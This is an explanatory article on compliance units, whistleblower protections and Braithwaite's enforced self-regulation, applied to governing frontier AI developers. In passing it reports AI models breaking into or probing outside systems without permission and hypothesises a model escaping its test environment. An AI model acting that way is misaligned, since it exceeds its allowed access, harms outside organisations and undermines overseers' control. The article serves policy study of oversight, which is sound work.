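# Independent compliance units and whistleblower channels in AI companies

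## Compliance units, whistleblower channels and the information regulators lack

A compliance unit is a group of staff whose job is to check that their company follows its rules and to demand correction when it doesn't. A whistleblower channel lets a person report wrongdoing or danger to someone inside the company or to a public authority. Both are older than the AI industry. They matter to it because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of the evidence about what those models can do and how they go wrong. As of December 2026, the main frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, along with Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

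### What a regulator can see

A developer may test a new model and find that it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A model under test may get out of its closed environment and reach another company's network before an engineer stops it. Managers may release a model before their staff have finished a test the company had promised to run. Each of these facts first appears in the company's own logs and messages, and officials outside the company have no ordinary way of learning about it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, who release it by choice, by industry custom or because a rule requires it.

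When a model is sold to the public, outsiders can learn about it from sources its developer does not control. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, outside research, press coverage and the attention of competitors. None of these exist for a model that only the developer's staff use. Such a model may also run with fewer safeguards and wider access, such as to the company's code or to the systems that start new training runs. Regulators cannot find out on their own which internal models exist, how capable they are or what the staff do with them.

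Mandatory filings narrow this gap only slightly. California requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York will require the same from January 2027. The summary does not include the underlying test data, and when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, neither statute gave officials an independent way to check it. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem with rules that let officials demand detailed records. An official must already know which company and model to ask about, which is the information missing for internal models. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

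*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws that month, one creating a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators and the other creating a register of AI auditors. Certification alone does not give the state access to a company's test data.

Disclosures in the autumn of 2026 gave some idea of how much information AI companies hold internally. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached American and Australian government websites. The Axios reporter Mills (2026) then revealed the scale of the investigations under way at OpenAI and Anthropic in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased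 AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. That article relies on more than two dozen sources, mostly unnamed, so neither readers nor regulators can check its details without access to the companies' records.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It typically covers catastrophic risks such as biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over the model itself. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Many of these frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California has since made them binding for the largest developers.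 The maximum fine for a company that breaks its own framework is one million dollars per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

A fine deters only if someone can notice the breach. If a framework commits a developer to finish a set of weapons-related tests before any release, the public sees the release and perhaps a document stating that testing took place. Only a few employees know whether the testers had enough time with the final version of the model, or whether a manager overruled their objections. Homewood and colleagues point out that even board members, senior managers and staff in other departments may know no more than a customer does about whether their colleagues follow the framework.

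Some breaches are also a matter of judgement. Developers largely decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January and then adjusts it daily throughout February. No single adjustment looks important, yet by March the model may have abilities that the January assessment never covered. Hardly anyone except people close to the work could say that the company should have tested the model again.

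Following a framework does not prove that a model is safe, because the framework may be too weak. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews, which check whether the company did what it promised, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the promise was strict enough. A compliance unit judges the company's conduct against its existing rules. It may notice that a rule is too lax, but that is a different finding from a breach.

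### Who does the checking

Several groups inside an AI company might notice a breach, and they differ in what they look at and whom they answer to. A safety team researches, tests for or reduces the risks of the company's models. For example, its members might spend a month trying to get a new model to plan a cyberattack and then write up their findings. The term covers both teams that can only advise and teams that can delay a release.

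A compliance unit checks whether a company is following the rules. At an AI company, it would compare the tests in a model's release file with those promised in the safety framework, and would tell managers to stop the release if one was missing. The compliance director heads the unit.

Internal audit is further removed from the daily work. It checks the company's risk management for the board of directors and is independent of the managers it checks. An internal auditor at an AI company might examine whether the safety team had enough time with each model over the past year, and report the findings to the board without first clearing them with the executives who set release dates.

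One team can do more than one of these jobs, particularly in a young company. This saves money, but a team that designs a safeguard and then certifies it has an incentive to approve its own work.

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Lau and colleagues, it commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to keep risk management staff independent and to give them appropriate resources. Neither the accord nor the Code settles who sets an oversight team's budget or who can dismiss its head.

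### Channels, retaliation and protected disclosures

An employee who learns of a danger can report it in several places, including internal channels such as a hotline, a compliance officer or the board. Two OpenAI employees simply emailed top executives about weak security, months before the company's models attacked outside organisations. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to be done as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

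An external channel leads to a regulator, a prosecutor or another public authority. One example is the online whistleblower form of the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The insiders who spoke to Mills used neither route, since they went to the press. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) support strong protection for reports to authorities but do not recommend that American lawmakers protect public disclosure, a step they call unprecedented in the United States. There is also a safety argument for confidential routes. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help hostile groups reproduce it. It also warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff.

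Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that an employer inflicts on someone for reporting a concern. Ganz and Koch include quieter forms such as punitive transfers, withheld promotions and threats. They also give two reasons why the risk of retaliation weighs heavily on employees in the AI industry. Self-reported figures suggest that equity makes up roughly half of a typical Anthropic engineer's pay, and many employees in the industry depend on their employer for a visa.

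Outsiders often cannot tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former employees allege that OpenAI dismissed them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The two accounts differ on the managers' motive, and the company holds most of the evidence about that.

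A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. The protection depends on what the person reports and to whom. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a company's internal tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with biological weapons once a user gets around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. California's general whistleblower statute would protect that employee only if the release broke a law or regulation. Bommasani and colleagues note the same problem with safety frameworks, since a company can ignore its own safety policy and create a clear risk without breaking any law.

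Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this gap in a 2024 open letter on the "right to warn". California's 2025 law SB 53 closed part of the gap for certain staff. Members of safety teams face a further problem because they raise risks as a routine part of the job. Ganz and Koch point out that in some American states an employer can argue that such reports are ordinary work and therefore not protected.

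### Three ways for the facts to get out

The company's own mandatory reports are the most regular source. They include the quarterly summaries and notices of serious incidents, which in California are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The company knows the most about what happened, so an honest report from it is hard to improve on. But management controls the wording and often decides whether an event counts as an incident. Kwon and Casper add that incident reports record failures and leave out the normal operations that came before them. A regulator may therefore have had no chance to anticipate an accident before it is reported.

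A compliance unit with a duty to report takes part of the decision about what regulators learn away from management. In enforced self-regulation, the model that John Braithwaite set out in 1982, the compliance director must tell the regulator whenever management overrules the unit. At an AI company, the director would not need to send every test result. If the director briefly reported that managers had released a particular model against the unit's advice, the regulator would know which company to question and which records to demand. This would ease the circular difficulty that Kwon and Casper describe. Kodama and Chen's guide to the Californian and European rules lists incident reports, protections for whistleblowers and support for risk management staff, but no duty to tell the regulator when management overrules a compliance unit.

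The remaining source is an individual who chooses to report. This person may work in the safety team, in the compliance unit or in neither, and needs no approval from superiors. But according to Kwon and Casper, the person must recognise the problem, understand why it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their career even where the law offers protection. The agency that receives the report also needs staff who can understand its technical content, which Ganz and Koch treat as a requirement of good law.

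Individual whistleblowers matter most where the compliance unit is missing or has failed. Without a unit, nobody has a duty to tell the regulator what management would prefer to keep quiet. Managers may also capture an existing unit, so that it serves the people it should be checking. For example, a compliance director might agree with the chief executive to record an unfinished test as complete. The director sends no notice to the regulator, and the company's next summary shows no problem. A tester who knows that the work stopped halfway can still go to the regulator. That possibility may also deter the director, who cannot count on everyone who saw the file to stay silent.

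Real whistleblowers often move outwards in this way. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. The sample is small and consists of well-known cases in which the report succeeded, so these shares may not hold for whistleblowers in general. However, Beri and Baker note that earlier research without this bias towards famous cases found the same movement.

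Whistleblowers cannot fully replace a sound compliance unit. A unit can examine every release, but a whistleblower reports a breach only if they happen to see it and decide to act. If a regulator receives no such reports in a year, it cannot tell whether the company followed its rules or employees stayed silent about breaches.

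## Enforced self-regulation and the duty to report management to the regulator

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, proposed a way to regulate companies that the state could never afford to inspect properly. Braithwaite had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, partly in joint work with the legal scholar Brent Fisse. He thought detailed government regulation was slow, costly and bad for innovation, but that trusting companies to regulate themselves was naive. Under his scheme, each company writes its own rules and pays for most of the inspection, while the state approves the rules and can punish anyone who breaks them.

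### How the scheme works

1. The company writes rules that fit its own business.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or returns them if they are too weak. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment before it decides.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance unit. The unit looks for violations, tells managers to correct them and can recommend discipline for the people responsible.
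4. Management follows the unit's advice or refuses.
5. If management refuses, the compliance director must tell the agency. A director who stays silent commits a crime.
6. The agency audits the unit and makes spot checks of its own to see whether the unit is missing violations. It prosecutes where necessary, especially companies that undermine their units.

The legislature would set a minimum standard for the rules. For coal mining, Braithwaite suggests that Congress could tell the mine safety agency to approve only rules expected to produce better results than the existing law. Congress could also tell the agency to approve rules with the aim of halving deaths and injuries by a given year. Above the minimum, rules could differ between firms. A company building a new plant can meet a strict pollution limit more cheaply than a company with an old one, so a regulator could set a stricter limit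 for it.

Specific rules would make prosecution easier. Most countries could prosecute a company whose accounts were not "true and fair", but the company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. If the company had written down exactly how it valued its assets, and the agency had approved the method, any departure from it would be a violation.

Company rules could also change faster than general ones. When researchers find that an industrial chemical causes cancer, an agency may spend years drafting a rule to suit every industry that uses the chemical. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency would tell all the companies to write stricter rules at once. Companies that agreed would be following their new rules while the agency was still arguing with the others.

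The compliance director must report to the agency when management lets a violation continue or ignores advice to discipline the people responsible. To enforce this duty, the agency would subpoena the unit's files after discovering an offence. If the files showed that the unit had known about the offence and management had done nothing, a director who had not told the agency would face prosecution. Braithwaite expected a few such prosecutions to persuade directors to report the company rather than risk prison.

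He also suggests that each director sign a quarterly declaration that either management had corrected every violation the unit found or the director had reported the failure to the government. A footnote mentions a weaker duty, under which the director would report refusals only to the board or to a committee of outside directors. The regulator would then still depend on what the company chose to tell it.

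Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982, though no regulator ran all of it. Airlines wrote the flight paths and safety procedures for new routes, and national authorities approved and enforced them. American mine operators wrote roof-support plans for their mines. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received sixty days in prison for failing to follow an approved roof plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company wrote and the state approved.

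### Why company inspectors find more

Company inspectors can spend far more time at each site than government inspectors. Braithwaite visited the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, where headquarters sent inspectors, normally three, twice a year without warning for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew about the visit in advance. At five working days per visit, the company spent at least thirty inspector-days a year on the plant, compared with the government's one.

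Figures from the securities industry support the same conclusion. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, a self-regulatory body, inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year the US Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers who were not members.

In the drug industry, company inspectors also tended to be better trained than officials, and they knew their employer's products. Employees told them more than they told officials. One American executive said that his company instructed staff to answer only the questions that inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked. The company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything and expect an answer. However, company inspectors were not always welcome, and a production manager in Guatemala called the auditors from headquarters "a pain in the ass".

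Internal compliance staff can use some methods that officials can't. One quality manager feared that if his laboratory staff measured a drug at 80 percent strength, they would assume they had made a mistake and write down 100 percent, so he sometimes slipped weak samples into the tests to see whether they would report the defect. At another company, a medical director suspected that a scientist had run ten trials of a drug and invented the results of ninety more. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug was gone. An outside investigator might have alarmed the scientist into pouring away enough of the drug to match the invented results.

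This evidence comes mostly from confidential interviews, and the companies with strong inspection groups were among the more reputable in their industry. It shows what company inspectors can find, but not whether managers will correct it. Braithwaite says that voluntary programmes stop many violations that cost the company money or make no difference to its profits. They also stop some profitable violations, because strictness keeps staff committed to the rules. But managers commonly ignore more costly advice, and the director's duty to report is meant for those cases.

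### The secrecy bargain

If regulators can read everything a compliance unit writes, its staff may start writing for the regulators. The FDA faced this problem in 1978, when it issued rules for laboratories that test drugs. The rules followed allegations that drug companies had replaced animals that fell ill during experiments. Each laboratory had to have a quality assurance unit that monitored the work and regularly reported to management, so managers could no longer claim that nobody had told them about a violation.

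The industry objected that a unit would be less frank if FDA officials could read its findings or consumer groups could get them through freedom of information law. The FDA accepted this argument and adopted a policy that its inspectors would not request the unit's findings or the records of corrective action. Inspectors could still check that the unit had effective systems, and a court could still order a company to disclose a report.

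Under this arrangement, a quality assurance unit could report a serious violation, management could ignore it, and an FDA inspector could visit the laboratory without learning of the disagreement. Braithwaite would instead keep the unit's routine reports private only as long as management follows its advice, and would require the director to report each refusal to the agency. If a unit finds forty violations in a year and management corrects thirty-nine, the director reports only the remaining one.

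Even though the internal reports are secret, government inspectors can prosecute the company for an uncorrected violation if they discover it themselves. Braithwaite admits that it is ethically awkward for the state not to read records that may describe crimes, but he argues that without frank internal reports, hardly anyone would learn of most of these offences.

Companies also need some assurance that the agency will not punish candour. In 1979 SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, praised the employee who discovered them and told the FDA that it was recalling 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Braithwaite that they were discouraged when an FDA press release implied that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

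### The Kepone calculation

Braithwaite uses a pollution case to show why managers would give in to a compliance director. Allied Chemical illegally released the pesticide Kepone into the James River in Virginia. Kepone earned its maker only about $600,000 a year, but the pollution eventually cost Allied almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary payments to make up for the damage.

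Let *p* be the chance that the authorities detect the violation. On one year's profit, the violation pays only if

*p* × $30,000,000 < $600,000,

so *p* must be below 0.02, or 2 percent. At a 1 percent risk, the expected cost is $300,000 and the company still comes out $300,000 ahead. Where an inspector visits for one day a year, managers could easily believe that the risk is that low.

If a compliance director is certain to report the violation and the report always leads to the full cost, *p* rises to 1 and the company loses $29.4 million. Even if the agency acted on only one report in ten, the expected cost would be $3 million, five times the profit.

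The 2 percent threshold is only a rough figure, above all because it uses a single year's profit. A violation hidden for ten years would earn $6 million and would pay if the total risk of detection over that time were below 20 percent. The calculation also treats all of Kepone's profit as a gain from polluting, although Allied might have earned part of it lawfully. An early report would probably have led to a smaller bill, since less of the pesticide would have reached the river. The director's report deters because the eventual cost is many times larger than the gain.

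Braithwaite adds that Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. A compliance unit that threatened to go to the Environmental Protection Agency would have forced senior managers to confront the problem earlier, and Braithwaite has little doubt that they would then have fixed it.

### Objections

The paperwork may be manageable for the agency even if every company has its own rules. In coal mining, officials told Braithwaite that most plans took them only a couple of person-days to approve, although an innovative one could take up to thirty. About 90 percent of dust-control plans were questionnaires that the agency supplied and the company filled in.

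Capture is a more serious danger, because national campaigners who would fight a weaker pollution standard may never notice a lenient permit for one factory. Braithwaite answers that local people sometimes care more than national groups do. For example, protests by miners had forced the mine safety agency to reverse its approval of some roof plans. Where local deals would be too dangerous, he wants a non-negotiable national limit, such as one on coal dust in mine air. Management may also capture the compliance unit. He proposes safeguards inside the company, such as not letting managers control the budget of the unit that inspects them, but he regards the director's criminal liability as the best protection.

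He concedes that there is no satisfactory answer to companies writing evasive rules. A company's lawyers will spend more time on its rules than any official will, and some will slip in provisions whose effect the agency misses. The law could at least punish a company more severely for having no rules than for breaking them. He suspects that simple rules for one company are no easier to evade than complex rules for a whole industry, but says only evidence can settle this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns of a related problem, "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt documents and review procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what they do.

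A compliance director could also become too powerful. Managers might give in even when they expected to win in court, because they did not want shareholders and banks to see the company divided. The company might then do more than the rules were meant to require. At an AI company, a director could delay an important release over a trivial gap in the paperwork. Braithwaite lists over-compliance as a disadvantage of the scheme and offers no remedy for it.

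Small firms cannot support an independent unit, so government inspectors would continue to check them directly. These firms could still write their own rules, choose a standard set from the agency, or copy another company's rules from a public register. Medium-sized firms might choose whether to join the scheme. Even the largest firms would face occasional government inspections to keep their compliance units alert.

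### Outside groups and later criticism

Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite revised the proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and made it one option among several. They describe a pyramid of regulatory strategies with voluntary self-regulation at the bottom. The state moves up towards direct control and punishment if companies perform badly, and back down if they improve. Enforced self-regulation is in the middle. A company has a reason to write serious rules because the state may otherwise impose harsher ones.

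Under the book's proposal, the agency could also set default rules for any company that does not win approval for its own. It could make these defaults deliberately strict. For example, an AI regulator could require a government test before every release unless the developer had an approved safety framework. The developer would then have to show that its own rules were good enough, instead of the agency having to prove them too weak.

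The revised scheme gives outside groups a much larger role. In the 1982 version, they could comment on a company's draft rules. In the 1992 version, they also have representatives in the inspection unit where practical. For example, a trade union could be represented in a workplace safety unit. When management overrules the unit, both the agency and these groups hear about it. A separate chapter proposes a stronger role for them, which Ayres and Braithwaite call tripartism. Under it, a public interest group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations and can itself prosecute the company.

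Tripartism is meant to make capture harder. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a 1986 study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies than to prosecute them when the agencies oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired many of them from that industry. These conditions build useful trust but also make capture and corruption easier. A union that knows management has overruled the compliance unit can object if the agency does nothing. Companies may capture the outside group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to have the same information and a chance to take its place.

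Most later criticism is about responsive regulation in general, and little of it deals with the compliance director. Scott, in *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, reports that some lawyers object that regulators treat similar conduct differently from one company to the next, and that outsiders often cannot see why. He thinks regulators could meet both concerns by publishing their enforcement policies and activities. Other critics see the softer British version of the approach as a way to weaken enforcement even where a company deserves a harsh penalty. Scott once thought Braithwaite paid too much attention to the state, but now calls this a misreading.

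Scott describes a "broken pyramid", in which a regulator has only warnings and drastic penalties, such as taking away a company's licence. Most violations are not bad enough to justify a drastic penalty, so companies do not believe the threat. A compliance director's report would do little good if the regulator had no proportionate way to respond.

There is little evidence on whether the wider approach works. Ivec and Valerie Braithwaite (2015) collected dozens of examples from agencies' websites and public documents in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*. They did not evaluate the results, and they warn that some agencies may have endorsed the principles without putting them into practice.

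### Applying the model to frontier AI

Frontier developers already write their own safety frameworks, which is the first element of the scheme. The usual argument for this arrangement resembles the one from 1982. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, objects that the companies both write and enforce these rules, with nobody verifying them, and may weaken them under competitive pressure.

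According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks differ considerably in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and how far they commit a developer to act. For example, one company may promise to delete a dangerous model, while another promises only to pause development. Enforced self-regulation would allow these differences as long as every framework met a minimum standard.

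The United States has no agency that applies such a standard to developers' frameworks and can send them back. The proposal closest to Braithwaite's is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It points out that existing state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate, and that developers can revise their commitments at will. Companies currently tend to approve their own frameworks. Google's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), leaves the review of updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

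California's law is closer to another example in Braithwaite's article than to his full scheme. Under the US Clean Water Act, companies that handled oil had to write plans for preventing spills and could face penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred, but companies had to follow its guidelines, and a professional engineer had to certify each plan. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, but no official or outside engineer has to approve a framework before it takes effect.

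The compliance director can report a violation only if management has broken a clear rule. Suppose a company promises in its framework to do "appropriate" testing for biological risks. The compliance unit wants another month of tests, and management says the tests so far are appropriate. The director can report a disagreement, but not a clear violation. If an agency had insisted on a list of tests when it approved the framework, the director could report which ones were missing. An approval requirement would also stop management from deleting an inconvenient test from the framework shortly before a release.

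The US government reviews some models, which is different from approving a company's rules. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation, in which a developer needs the government's permission at set points before going further with a model. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* described the government's review of new models in August 2026 as effectively voluntary. ARI later said that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases, using criteria it has not specified. Such a review can stop a dangerous product, but it gives a compliance unit no approved rules to enforce between releases, including while the developer's staff are using a model internally.

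Congress may create an AI regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require a licence for each model before release. None of the three was law in early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no AI bill from the summer's committee votes had yet reached the House floor.

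The European Union is further along. Its Code of Practice sets common commitments on testing, security and risk management, and the European Commission begins enforcement in August 2026, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the authorities' powers to investigate AI systems as extensive. These powers help an agency find violations, but they are separate from the power to return a weak framework before the company begins to rely on it.

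ARI's blueprint would supply several of the missing parts. The government would set minimum standards for every framework, and its examiners would check whether the framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. A permanent team would oversee each developer's safety practices, much as the US Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out the framework. That officer would manage the safety programme, unlike Braithwaite's compliance director, who checks the managers who do. ARI's regulator would rely on its examiners, incident reports and whistleblowers to find out when management had refused to correct a violation.

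A proposal in Lawfare is modeled on American finance, where an industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes binding rules that the government must approve. That body succeeded the dealers' association in Braithwaite's inspection figures. The proposal would provide the missing government approval, but its rules would cover a whole industry. Ayres and Braithwaite call that coregulation and distinguish it from rules that each company writes for itself.

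The small number of frontier developers would make it easier for the agency to review each company's framework under Braithwaite's scheme. If it spent a hundred person-days on each framework, far more than any mine plan took, ten developers would take a thousand person-days, or about five full-time staff for a year. But a regulator that dealt with only ten companies in one industry, and hired its experts from them, would meet most of the conditions in the Australian study that make capture easier. This strengthens the case for telling an outside group when management overrules the compliance unit. The notice could name the model and the rule without describing any dangerous capability.

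Measurement is a harder problem. A drug inspector can compare a batch with a known specification, such as 100 percent strength, but AI has few settled standards of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation depends on does not exist yet, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments. A compliance unit can still check whether a promised test took place, but people will often disagree about whether the result shows that a model is safe enough. Management can use that uncertainty to reject the unit's advice.

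There is also less reason to expect restraint from the chief executive of an AI company. In some American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality control director, and had to do so in writing. Braithwaite thought that presidents would rarely take the risk, because losing one batch mattered little to them. The head of an AI company has more at stake in a new flagship model, and may have promised it to investors and customers. The compliance director would probably have to report refusals from the top of the company, and people do not always make the reports the law requires. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest combining reporting duties with incentives such as protection from liability.

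A small penalty deters little, even when a violation is certain to be reported. Suppose a developer earns an extra $50 million by releasing a model before its tests are complete. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would leave it with $49 million, although lawsuits and bad publicity could add to the cost. Allied's eventual costs were about fifty times the yearly profit from Kepone. A $1 million fine would match that ratio only if the early release earned $20,000.

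## What keeps a compliance unit independent, and the record of mandated units

A duty to report management to the regulator achieves little if the compliance director is unwilling to disagree with management. The company pays the director, funds the unit and employs everyone the unit inspects. Braithwaite saw two ways this could weaken a unit. Its staff might come to care more about the company's output than about its rules, or managers might pressure staff who still cared about the rules.

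### Loyalty inside the unit

Misplaced loyalty is hard to detect because nobody gives an improper order. Suppose a compliance officer at an AI company lets an unfinished test pass because a rival is about to release a similar model and she wants her company to win. Management has not overruled anyone, so there is nothing to report.

Braithwaite thought this danger "somewhat overstated", at least in the drug industry. Compliance staff there earned promotion and respect by finding and correcting problems, and their careers depended more on meeting their unit's goals than on the company's profits. Drug companies also had reason to want strict inspectors, since a defective product could bring legal trouble and angry customers. These incentives may be weaker at an AI developer that pays its staff largely in equity, because a compliance officer with a large shareholding gains when a release raises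 the company's value.

For workplace safety, Braithwaite suggested putting workers or union representatives in the unit, because they would be less willing to trade their own safety for profit. They would serve short terms, to give management less time to win them over. He cites the San Onofre nuclear power plant in California, where the federal workplace safety agency accepted monthly inspections by managers and workers as an alternative to its own. If management rejected a recommendation from the inspectors, it had to explain why. The idea fits AI less well, because a dangerous model may threaten the public as much as the people who built it.

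### Pressure from management

When a drug is in short supply and large customers are threatening to go elsewhere, a marketing manager may ask the quality control manager to pass a batch that is almost good enough. A plant manager with a production target may ask the same. Braithwaite's remedy is to keep such managers out of the unit's chain of command by having the compliance director report directly to the chief executive or the board's audit committee. If only the company's president can overrule the director, and must do so in writing, a marketing manager gains nothing by pressuring the unit, and there is a record of who made the decision.

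A company with several divisions needs a compliance head in each. Braithwaite wants each head to report to a superior in the compliance unit, with only a secondary link to the division's chief executive. That superior would hire and fire the divisional heads and set their yearly bonuses. The central compliance unit would control the divisional units' budgets.

Other safeguards involve the regulator. A footnote suggests that a company might have to tell the agency when it dismisses a compliance director, and why. Braithwaite also wanted directors to sign a quarterly declaration, in which a director who had recommended disciplinary action against a senior manager would have to state whether the company had taken it.

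These rules leave a gap because the director of the whole unit, unlike the compliance head of a division, has no superior in the unit. If the chief executive can dismiss the director, the director reports to the person best able to punish an unwelcome finding. It would be safer for the director to report to a committee of outside board members.

### Why independence is never complete

Readers of Braithwaite's early drafts worried about the unit's independence more than any other part of the scheme. He conceded that nobody could fully guarantee it. If the law prevented executives from controlling the unit through reporting lines, they would try to control it through its budget. If they lost control of the budget, they could still refuse travel requests, give the unit poor offices or keep reshuffling its staff. A regulator would find these decisions hard to punish because each could have an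 innocent explanation.

Braithwaite thought a unit could work anyway, partly because he had seen many drug companies with tough units that often won arguments with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. He also had evidence from American coal mines, where a designated miner checked the air, roof supports and conveyors before each shift, put up a "danger" sign at any hazard and wrote it in a book that government inspectors could read. These miners regularly recorded serious violations of the law, although Braithwaite had no doubt that they left some out.

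The mines are a favourable case. An examiner who ignored a weak roof put fellow miners at risk, and the task was a quick search for hazards, not an audit of the whole company. The mine also had little reason to discourage honest entries, because government inspectors ignored a recorded violation if the mine had since corrected it.

His other reason was that chief executives have less control over their companies than outsiders imagine. They need the cooperation of many departments and can't fight all of them. Braithwaite compares a coal company president who wants to trim the safety staff with a university president who wants to reorganise the geography department. This limit on their power protects a unit that already has some standing, for instance because a senior vice-president leads it. A new unit in a young AI company would have few allies.

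### Seven tests for a compliance unit

Braithwaite did not arrange his safeguards as a checklist, but they translate into seven questions about any unit:

1. Does its head report to the chief executive or a board committee, and not to a manager whose work the unit checks?
2. Are the head's appointment, dismissal and pay out of the hands of the managers under inspection?
3. Is the unit's budget out of their hands too?
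4. Can only someone at the top of the company overrule the unit, and only in writing?
5. Must the company notify the regulator, with reasons, when it dismisses the head?
6. Must the head tell the regulator when management refuses to correct a violation, on pain of prosecution?
7. Must the head regularly sign a declaration that management has corrected every violation, or that the regulator knows about the rest?

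A unit could satisfy the first four conditions and still leave the regulator uninformed. Its head might have a secure job, a generous budget and direct access to the board, but the board might ignore every warning without the regulator finding out.

### Compliance officers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires the companies behind these services to set up a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The function must have enough authority and resources, and access to the management body, which in many companies is the board of directors.

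The head of the function must be an independent senior manager and reports directly to the management body. The company cannot remove the head unless that body approves first. This protects the head from a product manager or chief executive acting alone, but not from the management body itself, which needs no outside consent and does not have to tell the regulator why it removed someone. Article 41 refers to the body's "supervisory and managerial functions", so the body may include some of the executives whose decisions the head has to check.

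Article 41 requires the compliance head to tell regulators little. The company gives the European Commission and the national regulator the head's name and contact details, and compliance officers must cooperate with both. The head "may raise concerns", but the article provides for raising them with the management body. If the head warned the board that a new recommendation system would expose children to harmful material, and the board launched it anyway, Article 41 would not oblige the head to inform the Commission.

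The Commission has other ways to find out. Companies must assess the risks of their services every year, and also before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. They also send the Commission the results of each assessment and an outside auditor's report. The Act therefore relies on auditors and document requests for the information Braithwaite wanted the compliance director to supply.

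### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. These include public authorities and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on data protection law and monitors whether it complies.

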